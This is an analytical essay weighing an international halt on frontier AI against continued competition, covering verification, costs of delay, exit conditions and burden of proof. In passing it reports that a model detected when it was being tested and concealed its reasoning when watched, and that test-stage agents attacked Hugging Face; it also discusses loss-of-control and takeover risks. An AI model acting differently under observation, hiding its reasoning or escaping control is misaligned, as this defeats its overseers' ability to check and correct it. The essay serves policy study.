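Like nuclear plants, frontier data centres are big, expensive and dependent on a few suppliers. Small clusters and research on algorithms are more like biology, where dangerous work can take place in ordinary buildings and looks much like legitimate work. A halt would also have less room for failure than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has survived four more countries acquiring nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many.

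A more modest halt could follow the example of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left underground nuclear tests legal because they were difficult to detect. It would ban only training that required more than about 10,000 chips. Inspectors could enforce this ban more reliably than a broader one, but it would protect people for a shorter time.

### How ready the tools are

Governments could start using some of these methods almost immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human intelligence, including spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. Scher agrees that whistleblower programmes and interviews would be straightforward, but he thinks much of the technology for monitoring what chips do still needs significant research.

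The most useful tool still missing is a secure control built into the chip, which would let inspectors monitor the chip remotely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a control able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. More than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress. Until such controls exist, inspectors would need continuous access to data centres, or owners would have to switch their chips off.

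Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they reviewed focus more on policing known facilities than on finding hidden ones, although finding hidden ones is harder. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect sites smaller than their figure of 10,000 chips, which reflects what open researchers can find. But laws, commercial secrecy and national sovereignty may obstruct inspectors before they reach that technical limit.

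Two to five years is about as long as the whole margin at threefold progress and k = 100. If governments waited for better chips before starting a halt, they would face better algorithms, more existing hardware and perhaps secret data centres. Starting sooner would mean relying on inspectors and shutdowns for much of that margin.

Governments can do some of the preparation for a halt before deciding whether to halt. MIRI's *Summary* describes a path to a treaty in which the United States and China begin by tracking their own chips and researching verification, and later notify each other of major training runs. None of these steps requires either country to halt, and a register of chips made now would be more complete than one made after governments had a reason to hide chips.

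## What a halt costs and when it would end

Even a halt that everyone obeyed would delay medical and economic benefits and leave people exposed for longer to other dangers that advanced AI might reduce. These harms grow with every year the halt lasts. The risk that officials abuse their enforcement powers and the advantage that less careful developers could gain depend more on how governments design the halt than on how long it lasts. A jump in capability when the halt ends depends on both, since chips and algorithms accumulate over time unless the rules restrict them too.

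### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith supports slowing down but examines these costs in detail in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years. He works at Anthropic, but the essay, published in March, gives only his own views. They differ somewhat from those of Amodei, who later called pausing undesirable.

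He names three things that developers of advanced AI need in order to stay safe:

- *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely.
- *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be.
- *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

Restraint matters because safety progress takes time. At each stage, developers must learn how to make the next generation safe before they build it, even if AI does most of the research. Carlsmith therefore wants governments to start "building the brakes", so that they can halt development if the evidence gets worse. He expects even a short delay to help, because the first extra years of safety research would probably be the most valuable.

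Because a company acting alone gains little time and cannot stop the others, Carlsmith focuses on restraint that binds many developers. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, but still fairly pessimistic about both. He distinguishes "red-lighting" (stopping development) from "green-lighting" (approving further steps once they are safe enough). Red-lighting alone is simpler, but he doubts it could last for decades. He prefers rules that do both and apply again at each new level of capability.

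His greatest fears about restraint are that it will concentrate power and that democracies will unwisely give up ground to authoritarian states. He accepts that these harms could someday outweigh the benefits of the available kinds of restraint, even if a significant risk of misalignment remained.

### Medicine and wealth delayed

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures the harm of delay in lives lost. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. If it raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it now would lengthen the average life even at a 97% risk of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. But that calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, he often finds waiting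 worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years.

A simplified version of his model shows what determines the best delay. Let *P* be the chance that launching superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and suppose that research makes it fall exponentially at a rate *r* per year. Let *m* be the yearly risk of dying from other causes before the launch. If all that matters is surviving to enjoy a successful launch, waiting is worthwhile as long as

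r × P > m × (1 − P)

The left side is the risk of catastrophe that another year removes. The right side is the chance of dying that year when a launch would have gone well. With *P* starting at 50%, the best delays are:

| Yearly risk from other causes (m) | r = 0.02 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, Bostrom's figure for an average person | none | 9 years | 5 years |
| 0.75%, Carlsmith's figure for an average person | 30 years | 20 years | 7 years |
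| 0.1%, Carlsmith's figure for existential risks other than AI | 118 years | 39 years | 11 years |

In the first row, an earlier launch is better if safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait achieves enough. Carlsmith's 0.75% is the share of people who now die each year, so it suits a short delay. Bostrom's 2.5% comes from assuming that people have 40 years left on average and face the same risk of death every year, which overstates how many would die in the first few years.

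The choice between the first two rows and the last depends on whose interests count. Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today. Carlsmith gives the interests of future generations a lot of weight and thinks that ignoring them here would be a glaring moral omission. In the comments on a LessWrong copy of Bostrom's paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader feared that people would quote it as a general argument for speed. Bostrom, apparently, replied that he would not endorse the paper's stance all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible view.

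Bostrom also points out that older people have more to gain from an early launch. Haggstrom, who is 58, disagrees in *Full speed ahead*. He worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and he finds arguments for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

Under the model, supporters of a halt also have a reason not to demand near-certainty of safety. With r = 0.1, even someone who cared only about humanity's survival would stop waiting once *P* had fallen to about 1%. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would continue a halt at or below that level of risk without asking how fast safety is improving.

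People would keep some of the benefits of AI during a halt. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that today's models could still transform science, medicine and the economy, because people have barely begun to use them. MIRI's draft treaty would keep those models available and still allow research on medical diagnosis.

A halt at a higher level of AI capability would preserve more of AI's benefits. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario for a policy called Plan A. The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, keep AI at or below the level of top human experts, and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, AI and robots do about 85% of all work by 2035 in this scenario, and the economy grows by around 100% a year. These numbers illustrate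 a recommendation and are not evidence that such growth would happen. The scenario does show how the economy could keep growing without superintelligence, if people can control systems as capable as the best human experts.

Very long lives are the benefit most likely to need superintelligence, though even they may not need it. Bostrom thinks narrow AI or ordinary medicine might produce a breakthrough against ageing, especially over several decades. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. But he doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials. Anthony Aguirre proposes building only "tool AI", which would never combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith expects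 this to sacrifice more of the benefits than Aguirre hopes.

### Chips and algorithms that pile up

If companies kept making chips and improving algorithms during a halt, they could train far more powerful models as soon as it ended. Researchers call this an overhang. Bostrom warns that the resulting leap could be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to adapt to the systems in between.

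If computing power grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, developers' effective computing power grows 12-fold a year, or about 40-fold in 18 months and 250,000-fold in five years. If the halt also stopped the stock of chips from growing and slowed algorithmic progress to 12% a year, the increase would be only about threefold after ten years. The size of the overhang therefore depends more on what the halt covers than on how long it lasts. Destroying chips would shrink the overhang further but would increase the value of any chips that a cheating state had hidden.

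Extra chips can also make development safer, according to the economist Li Gan's model of a single AI company whose computing power doubles every six months (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026). If the company spends a year on safety research, it can then follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving much more for safety. In one version of this plan, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on risk and delay. This works only if the company doesn't use its extra chips to go faster and what it learns from early models still applies to later ones. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the percentages are only illustrations.

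Growing computing power also makes a halt harder to sustain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. If only the leader stopped, the other country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six months two years later, because it would have more chips. The leader would then have less time to notice cheating and respond, so the two countries would have to spend more on monitoring. In the main example, the pause remains worth its monitoring cost to both countries for about 19 months. That rises to 25 months if both also commit to safety research that the other can verify, and to 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, they have no reason to start. In this model, freezing the number of chips would keep the catch-up time from shrinking.

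### Power, surveillance and rivals

Carlsmith is not very worried about the power a domestic regulator would gain. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft without building any, and many manufacturers can compete under its rules. But there is no neutral regulator between countries. Governments might merge their AI work into one project, or a single country might use overwhelming military power to enforce the rules on everyone else. Bostrom adds that exempting national security from a pause could push AI development into the military, with less public oversight.

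Defenders of a halt reply that an unrestrained race could also concentrate power in the hands of whoever wins it. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some ways for authoritarian rule to develop, but they think the present course creates more. Governments could divide oversight among independent bodies, publish more about what those bodies do, and set expiry dates on their powers. Plan A would spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This would make it harder for any one of them to dominate, but inspectors would have more places to watch.

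How intrusive monitoring is depends on what governments want to stop. Counting chips and inspecting data centres intrudes mostly on companies. To be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms, governments would have to watch researchers worldwide, which Carlsmith finds much more frightening. They could instead accept some secret research and rely on controlling chips. He thinks a large coalition could hold back dangerous systems this way for at least a few years, but probably not for decades, because better algorithms would make any hidden chips more useful.

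A halt could also help developers who ignore it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint halt could stop progress in both countries, but Carlsmith thinks democracies might still lose some of their lead, because the halt could give authoritarian countries more time to catch up or access to secret methods. He criticises some people in AI safety for refusing to admit this. The Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, requires that any intervention not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

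Even people who want a global pause disagree about what careful developers should do without one. The blogger Scott Alexander argues that urging them to stop unilaterally could make things worse if the pause never comes, because the race would continue without the people most concerned about alignment. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. This moral argument for quitting largely fails to address Alexander's worry about the remaining developers. That worry is a much weaker objection to a halt that binds every leading developer.

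### What researchers would do with the time

Carlsmith would use the time mainly for alignment research, done largely by AI because human researchers are few and slow. A halt would therefore have to leave researchers enough computing power and sufficiently capable models. The training limits in MIRI's draft would allow much of this work. On an H100, one attempt by Chen and colleagues' automated researchers would take about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, about 1/5,000 of the threshold for oversight. But the draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, and its members would have to decide whether that restriction covers new alignment methods.

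The MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would rather use a halt to make people more intelligent, because they think alignment is too hard for today's humans. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade. Copying human brains into software could eventually provide faster researchers, but this also seems far off. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

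Some critics doubt that safety research can advance much during a halt, since researchers could not study the systems that matter most. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks or months after AGI exists and to remain quick for about another year. He therefore often favours reaching AGI quickly and pausing just before full deployment. His model, though, assumes that the catastrophe happens at launch. A system that can escape during testing is dangerous before then, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test. His plan also requires developers to stop when they are closest to the rewards of deployment.

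Existing models already give researchers plenty to study. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Researchers could work on both problems without building anything stronger. But under a complete freeze they could not find out whether their solutions work on the next generation, so the plan to align AI one small step at a time would stop at the last permitted step. Green-lighting would let researchers build the next model and test their methods on it, but each new model would bring some of the danger that the halt was meant to prevent.

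### How a halt could end

An exit condition determines how long a halt lasts and who can prolong it. One of the four options below is a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use.

| Exit condition | Who decides | Can it be met? | If it never is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus and public support | scientists and the public, by a measure that someone must choose | perhaps, but a lasting minority could prevent it | the halt continues |
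| Safety case | a regulator or international body | only if its experts can judge the evidence | development stays below the limit |
| Fixed period | whoever sets the date | always | does not arise, but development may resume before it is safe |
| None | a later legislature or the treaty's members | there is nothing to meet | the halt lasts until they repeal it or it collapses |

The Future of Life Institute's statement makes scientific consensus and public support the conditions for ending a halt. Someone would have to decide which scientists count and how many may disagree. The public could also withhold support for reasons unrelated to safety, such as fear of unemployment. Supporters of the statement may welcome this, because it would let people refuse superintelligence even if it were safe. Carlsmith objects to demanding formal proof or near-complete consensus, because waiting has its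 own dangers.

It is easier to say who would judge a safety case. Within one country, Carlsmith would have a neutral body review it, as regulators do for nuclear power. Internationally, Chinese experts might need to see the secret methods behind an American model before they could approve it, and the United States would expect those methods to leak. The judge also needs a standard. Gan cites an example standard from the AI Futures Project that would allow each company a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, which adds up to about 11% over a year. Even a sensible standard might be hard to apply. In Bostrom's model, tests usually catch terrible systems but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

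According to ITmedia, Plan A has governments relax the limits from a target date of 2040, once they have confirmed that AI is safe. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, thinks alignment can probably be solved but doubts the world will manage it in time.

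A fixed period protects against what Bostrom calls a "permaban", a brief pause that becomes permanent without anyone choosing it. But companies could stockpile chips and ideas for when the halt ends. Making the halt renewable would help, though how long it lasted would depend on what happens when the parties disagree. If the United States and China must both agree to renew it, either can end it by refusing, while if both must agree to end it, either can keep it going forever.

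Sanders and Casar propose a ban on superintelligence with no condition for ending it. Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake and that no ban would hold well enough to prevent it forever. Someone who values the benefits of superintelligence less could reject the first claim but would still have to answer the second.

### A year or two compared with decades

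At the current rate, about 120 million people would die from all causes during a two-year delay. Carlsmith's estimate implies a 0.2% risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI over the same period. Over 20 years, there would be 1.2 billion deaths and a 2% risk. Superintelligence might not have prevented most of these deaths or catastrophes, so the figures are close to upper limits on the harm caused by the delay itself. If only humanity's survival matters, lowering the risk from AI by 0.2 percentage points would justify the two-year delay, and lowering it by two points would justify the 20-year delay.

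The shorter delay is also easier to sustain. Governments could rely mainly on controlling chips, and fewer changes of leadership would threaten the agreement. The year or two that Amodei hopes to gain could be enough to improve tests and fix faults that researchers already understand. It would not be enough to create more intelligent humans, and probably not enough to solve alignment if current methods are fundamentally wrong. MIRI therefore wants a halt that could last for decades. Such a halt would depend much more on restricting research, and governments would have to maintain it long after the incidents that frightened them.

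A short halt can be wasted if it comes too early. Bostrom warns that people may conclude it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. Governments could begin with a two-year halt and extend it if safety research is making progress or new dangers appear. But they could not take back any algorithms discovered during it, so they would have to decide at the start whether to restrict research, before they knew how long the halt needed to last.

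## Setting up a comparison without a default strategy

Two people can agree about the downsides of a halt and the dangers of a race and still recommend opposite strategies, because they disagree about which strategy needs to be justified. Suppose that, on the evidence, prevention is 60% likely to be better than continued competition. A government that changes strategy only when it is 90% sure the alternative is better will keep competing if it is already competing, and will keep prevention if it started there. The same is true whenever the probability that prevention is better lies between 10% and 90%. The evidence on control, rivals and verification is too uncertain to move many people outside that range.

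Competition becomes the baseline when people describe it as simply what happens. Mateusz observes that advocates of racing commonly claim China would race whatever the United States did, so America has nothing to gain from diplomacy. Supporters of a halt must then answer every doubt about verification and exit conditions, while nobody asks for similar proof that a lead will last. But competition is also a choice, because companies decide to train the next model and governments decide to help them with data centres and export controls.

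Prevention is an active policy, because a halt requires inspectors, criminal penalties and perhaps military strikes. But people treat it as the default when they describe it as simply caution. They argue that superintelligence might kill everyone, so nobody should build it until developers have shown that it is safe. Supporters of a halt then don't have to show that inspectors could find secret clusters or that the halt could ever end.

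Both sides can claim to defend the status quo because the term has two meanings. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) distinguishes the present level of something from whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. A halt keeps AI capability close to its present level, whereas continued competition leaves present policy unchanged.

Calling an option the status quo affects how people judge it. Bostrom and Ord describe a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with reliable service chose what they already had, and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with less reliable service, 58.3% chose what they had and 5.8% chose the more reliable option. Any one study could have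 other explanations, but Bostrom and Ord say further experiments have ruled out many of them.

### Arguments about the burden of proof

The main reason for putting the burden of proof on developers is that the harm may be irreversible. A government can lift a mistaken halt on AI, but nobody can undo an extinction. This is a strong reason to take loss of control seriously. But a halt could also cause irreversible harm. People could die waiting for a cure, and a state that won dominance through a secret project might keep it forever. A fair comparison has to account for how large and how likely each of these harms is. If it already counts extinction as an enormous loss, also giving developers a heavier burden of proof counts the same harm twice.

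Delayed benefits, which people cite in favour of putting the burden on restrictors, raise the same problem. They are a disadvantage of prevention, and a comparison should count them once. The argument from freedom is different. It says people may act without permission unless someone has a good reason to stop them. Most versions make an exception for acts that endanger others without their consent, which is what critics accuse frontier developers of. The argument is therefore stronger against surveillance of ordinary researchers than against a limit on the largest training runs. Continued competition also restricts people's freedom, for example through export controls.

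The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2024) argues that risk frameworks derived from the precautionary principle suit today's generative models poorly, and that governments should regulate specific applications case by case. Case-by-case regulation works reasonably well if the harm comes from a particular use and regulators can respond to it. It doesn't address a system that escapes control in the laboratory before anyone has put it to use.

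Regulators have to make decisions with incomplete evidence, and a burden of proof is useful for determining who should supply what is missing. Developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, so it is reasonable to make them produce it. Governments that propose intrusive inspections can likewise be expected to show that the inspections work. But neither duty settles which strategy is better once the evidence is available.

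### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s and has since appeared in at least 14 international documents. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quotes a weak version and a strong one. Under the weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens. The strong version, from the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, puts the burden of proof on the proponent of a risky activity. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* adds that the strong version, unlike the weak one, is not limited to serious or irreversible damage.

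The weak version is sensible but doesn't settle which strategy is better. Under it, governments shouldn't wait for proof that superintelligence is dangerous, which is a good reason to register chips and develop inspections now. It is still an open question whether a halt would be "cost-effective".

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option creates some risk. Applied to AI, it forbids building superintelligence, which might kill everyone. It also forbids a halt, which might leave diseases uncured and drive research into secret laboratories, and threats of sabotage, which might start a war.

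Sunstein thinks people still find the principle helpful because they notice only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and they overlook the side effects of regulation. Supporters of either strategy can make these mistakes. The attack on Hugging Face is easier to picture than the deaths of patients whom a future medicine might have saved, and an American official may find Chinese dominance easier to picture than an accident at an American company.

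A narrower principle would apply only to catastrophes. Lawfare describes a widely held view that regulators facing an uncertain but nontrivial risk of catastrophe may use the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein warns that the rule causes serious problems if eliminating the worst case imposes high costs, gives up large benefits or creates uncertain new risks. A halt could do all three.

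Maximin may not favour a halt. The worst outcome of competition is extinction, but extinction is also possible under a halt, if a secret project loses control of a superintelligence. Because maximin compares only worst outcomes, it ranks the two strategies equally. Supporters of a halt can answer that extinction is much less likely under their strategy. They may be right, but this argument relies on probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

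### Testing for status quo bias

Bostrom and Ord devised their reversal test for a debate about raising human intelligence. It applies when people think that changing something in one direction would be bad. They then consider whether a change in the opposite direction would be good. If they reject both, they should explain why the present value is the best available. Few possible values could be so good that any small change would make things worse, so without an explanation there is reason to suspect bias.

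The test applies well to the pace of AI development. An official who opposes slowing down should say whether speeding up would be an improvement. Someone who thinks every month matters in the competition with China will say yes and pass the test. An official who wants neither has to explain why the current pace is better than a faster or slower one, because it results from chip supplies, investors' enthusiasm and rivalry between companies, none of which was likely to produce the safest speed.

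Supporters of a freeze at the level of late 2026 face a similar question: if more capable systems would be bad, would it be better to return to the models of 2023? They can reply that people have some experience with existing systems and none with stronger ones, and that businesses already depend on the existing ones. Bostrom and Ord accept both kinds of answer in principle. For instance, the United States may be right to keep its old units of measurement, because the disruption of switching to better ones could outweigh the benefits. But Bostrom and Ord insist that uncertainty favours leaving things alone only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains.

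Their double reversal test is meant to account for such costs. Suppose a discovery doubles the pace of AI development, and governments limit training to restore the original pace. A few years later, the gains from the discovery run out, so the limit now makes progress slower than it was originally. Someone who would still keep the limit then, all things considered, has a strong reason to support one today, without any discovery. Someone who would lift it has at least shown that they prefer the original pace for its own sake and are not merely resisting change.

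The test cannot settle the whole dispute. It works best for small changes in something that varies continuously, and Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that it is less conclusive for large ones. The step from today's systems to superintelligence is very large, so a person could consistently believe that slightly better AI would be good and superintelligence disastrous. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that defenders of the status quo can answer it in a way the two overlooked. Passing the test also doesn't show that a position is right, since people who want the fastest possible race and people who want a total ban both pass easily.

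### Four rules for comparing the strategies

A comparison that makes neither strategy the default can follow four rules:

1. Compare realistic versions of both strategies.
2. Carry every factual assumption across to both.
3. Include how each strategy fails as well as how it succeeds.
4. State whose interests count.

People often break the rule about realism by comparing the best case for their own plan with the worst case for the other. In a 2024 essay that Mateusz quotes, Amodei imagined a coalition of democracies that would cut rivals off from chips, gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. Its remaining adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same deal. It would be unfair to compare a version of this plan in which every step works with a halt that China secretly breaks.

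A realistic version of the competition strategy must allow for the possibility that China catches up or that the United States hesitates to use its lead. Mateusz points out that the United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, although it was then far stronger than either. It might be just as unwilling to use a temporary lead in AI. Supporters of prevention make the opposite mistake if they assume excellent inspectors under a halt but no safety work under competition. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that competing companies sometimes hold back.

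### Carrying an assumption across: "The Manhattan Trap"

Advocates of racing often assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive when they weigh the benefits of winning, but not when they weigh the dangers of racing. Katzke and Futerman built *The Manhattan Trap* around this inconsistency. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They then work out what else these assumptions imply.

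One consequence is that China might launch a preventive attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not understand what superintelligence can do, but then the United States would have little reason to race. The American project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or China might expect to win the race, but only if it were so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. China could also erase the American lead by stealing research, and if it couldn't steal the research, it would be more tempted to attack.

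Loss of control becomes more dangerous if superintelligence is decisive. A system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm its owner. It would also have to improve very quickly to outclass every rival AI, and fast progress makes control harder. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall. They claim only that it is more likely if superintelligence is decisive.

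Even if the United States kept control of the system and beat an authoritarian rival, it could lose its own democracy, which would defeat the purpose of the race. Whoever controlled the system would be stronger than every other American institution and every foreign army. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, asks how Congress could oversee an agency with that much power or how courts could enforce their rulings against it. A race would make the problem worse because the project would have to be fast and secret.

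A defender of racing could reply that the advantage might build up gradually and still become decisive, which would give developers more time to keep control. Katzke and Futerman consider this in a note and think it less likely, because rivals would see their defeat coming and have time to steal the technology or attack. The defender could also argue that a country can rely on nuclear deterrence until it finishes building superintelligence, though deterrence offers less protection against small-scale sabotage.

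The best reply is the paper's own example, which shows that racing can be rational for a state that fully accepts the danger to humanity. Suppose the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, they will build it.

But it leaves out war. If racing also carries a risk of an equally ruinous war before the system is finished, holding back becomes better once that risk exceeds about 11%, because the United States then avoids disaster in less than 89% × 90%, or about 80%, of cases. An agreement that cut China's chance of building superintelligence to below 10% would also make holding back better, even with no risk of war.

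The argument therefore shows that nobody can consistently claim the full benefits of decisive superiority while assuming only the modest risks of an ordinary technology. It doesn't establish that the risks outweigh the benefits, and it has little bearing on milder forms of competition, such as Anthropic's. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the wish to keep a general technological lead.

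Their own conclusion needs the same test. They argue that verification can be far from perfect, because states that fear a race will tolerate some doubt about each other. But if superintelligence is decisive, being cheated is also far worse, which makes a halt harder to trust. The paper's payoff table appears to have two entries swapped. In the order the text describes, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and being cheated 0. A state should then hold back if it is at least 11% sure that its rival will. If being cheated is worth −7 instead, that threshold rises to 50%.

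### Failures and interests

Plans for racing often end with victory, but Mateusz asks what would happen if the United States raced for a decisive advantage that turned out to be unattainable. Progress might stall, leaving little to show for the investment. The United States and China might advance together into a standoff like the Cold War, with proxy wars that could escalate. Or the United States might become strong enough to win a war, though with heavy losses, and still be unable to dictate terms to China. None of these outcomes requires AI to escape control, so an analysis that considers only victory and extinction misses them.

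Arguments for prevention can also leave out failures. Katzke and Futerman suggest that fear of war might be enough to enforce a treaty among rational states. A government would still need to know what to do about a leader who misjudges the danger, or about a halt that collapses after ten years with one side secretly ahead.

Nobody can list every way that frontier AI might go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes constructing hypothetical disasters systematically, alternating between imagining plausible events and estimating their losses and probabilities. Analysts should put equal effort into this for each strategy. Otherwise the strategy they examine more closely will look worse merely because they have thought of more disasters for it.

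A comparison can follow the other three rules and still mislead if it doesn't say whom an outcome is good for. Mateusz notes that advocates of American dominance usually don't specify this. When pressed, they may say it would be good for American, Western or democratic values, or for humanity in general. Katzke and Futerman's example shows how much the comparison depends on the answer. The table below adds to their example the assumption that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control.

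| Outcome | United States builds superintelligence | United States holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10% | 2% |
| American dominance | 90% | 0% |
| Chinese dominance | 0% | 18% |
| Nobody builds it | 0% | 80% |

American leaders who fear Chinese dominance as much as loss of control would do better to build advanced AI, because their chance of disaster is then 10% instead of 20%. Someone concerned only with humanity's survival would prefer that the United States hold back, which lowers the chance of disaster from 10% to 2%. China would also strongly prefer this, as would a middle power that feared domination by either country.

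However, counting everyone's interests does not guarantee support for restraint. If Chinese dominance were half as bad as extinction and American dominance did no harm, holding back would have an expected loss of 11% of an extinction, compared with 10% for building. Anyone who makes that argument on humanity's behalf should openly defend both judgements about dominance, since people outside the United States may not share them.

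### MIRI's four scenarios

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask the same four questions about each of four possible futures: what conditions it requires, what its main difficulties are, how governments could reduce them, and what success would look like. The report lists about 400 research questions and represents the views of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not of MIRI as a whole.

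In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In "US National Project", the American government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI development worldwide. In "Light-Touch", private development continues with little regulation, and "Threat of Sabotage" resembles MAIM. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four dangers, including "bad lock-in", in which the world becomes stuck with harmful values or a lasting tyranny.

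| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | low | low | low | medium |
| US National Project | high | low | high | high |
| Light-Touch | high | high | medium | medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | medium | low | high | medium |

Barnett and Scher prefer a halt and call the other three strategies "reckless and dangerous". Their ratings are their own judgements, but they don't always rate the alternatives poorly. They rate the risk of misuse as low under a national project because it would keep powerful models away from terrorists, and they admit that a halt could contribute to lock-in.

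The ratings are less fair to the alternatives on feasibility. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of a halt, but its low risk ratings assume that countries have already managed to establish one. A failed attempt might lead to secret projects and a higher risk of war. Their diagram of how the scenarios could develop also assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at every step, as its caption acknowledges. Light-Touch is labeled "default", but this gives it no advantage in the ratings. The benefits of AI appear only among the pros and cons, so a reader who looks only at the ratings will see no downside to delay.

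An appendix lists the assumptions the analysis depends on, including that alignment is hard, that a halt is politically and technically feasible, and that nobody wins a race to superintelligence because the system would probably be misaligned whichever country built it. A reader who thinks alignment is fairly easy would lower the loss-of-control ratings for both the national project and Light-Touch, but would still have to deal with the high risks of war and lock-in under a national project. A reader who doubts that China would join a halt could accept every rating and still reject Barnett and Scher's preference. The table would need another column to show that disagreement, giving the chance that each strategy can be put into practice.

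## Weighing the strategies under uncertainty

An analyst who holds both strategies to the same standard must still combine judgements about control, rivals and inspections that nobody can make with much confidence. Some simple methods can at least show which of these judgements the choice depends on. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrations, not estimates, and readers can substitute their own.

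### Expected loss

A strategy's expected loss is the sum of the losses from each possible outcome, each multiplied by its probability. For example, loss of control might count as a loss of 100 and dominance by a rival as a loss of 30. If their probabilities under continued competition are 15% and 20%, that strategy's expected loss is (0.15 × 100) + (0.20 × 30) = 21.

The expected loss from prevention depends on whether the halt holds. If it does, let the loss be 5, which covers delayed benefits and whatever risk remains. If it fails, a cheating state gains on those that complied, and the others may rush to catch up. Let the probabilities of the two harms then be 25% and 50%, for an expected loss of 25 + 15 = 40. If *p* is the probability that the halt holds, prevention is better when

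5p + 40(1 − p) < 21

which means that *p* must be above 19/35, or about 0.54. This is the break-even probability, at which the two strategies have the same expected loss. With *C* for the loss under competition, *H* for the loss if a halt holds and *F* for the loss if it fails, the general formula is

break-even p = (F − C)/(F − H)

Now suppose that AI is easier to control, so the probability of losing control falls to 5% under competition and 10% after a failed halt. *C* becomes 11 and *F* becomes 25, which raises the break-even probability to 0.70. Competition looks better than before, but a failed halt is also less dangerous.

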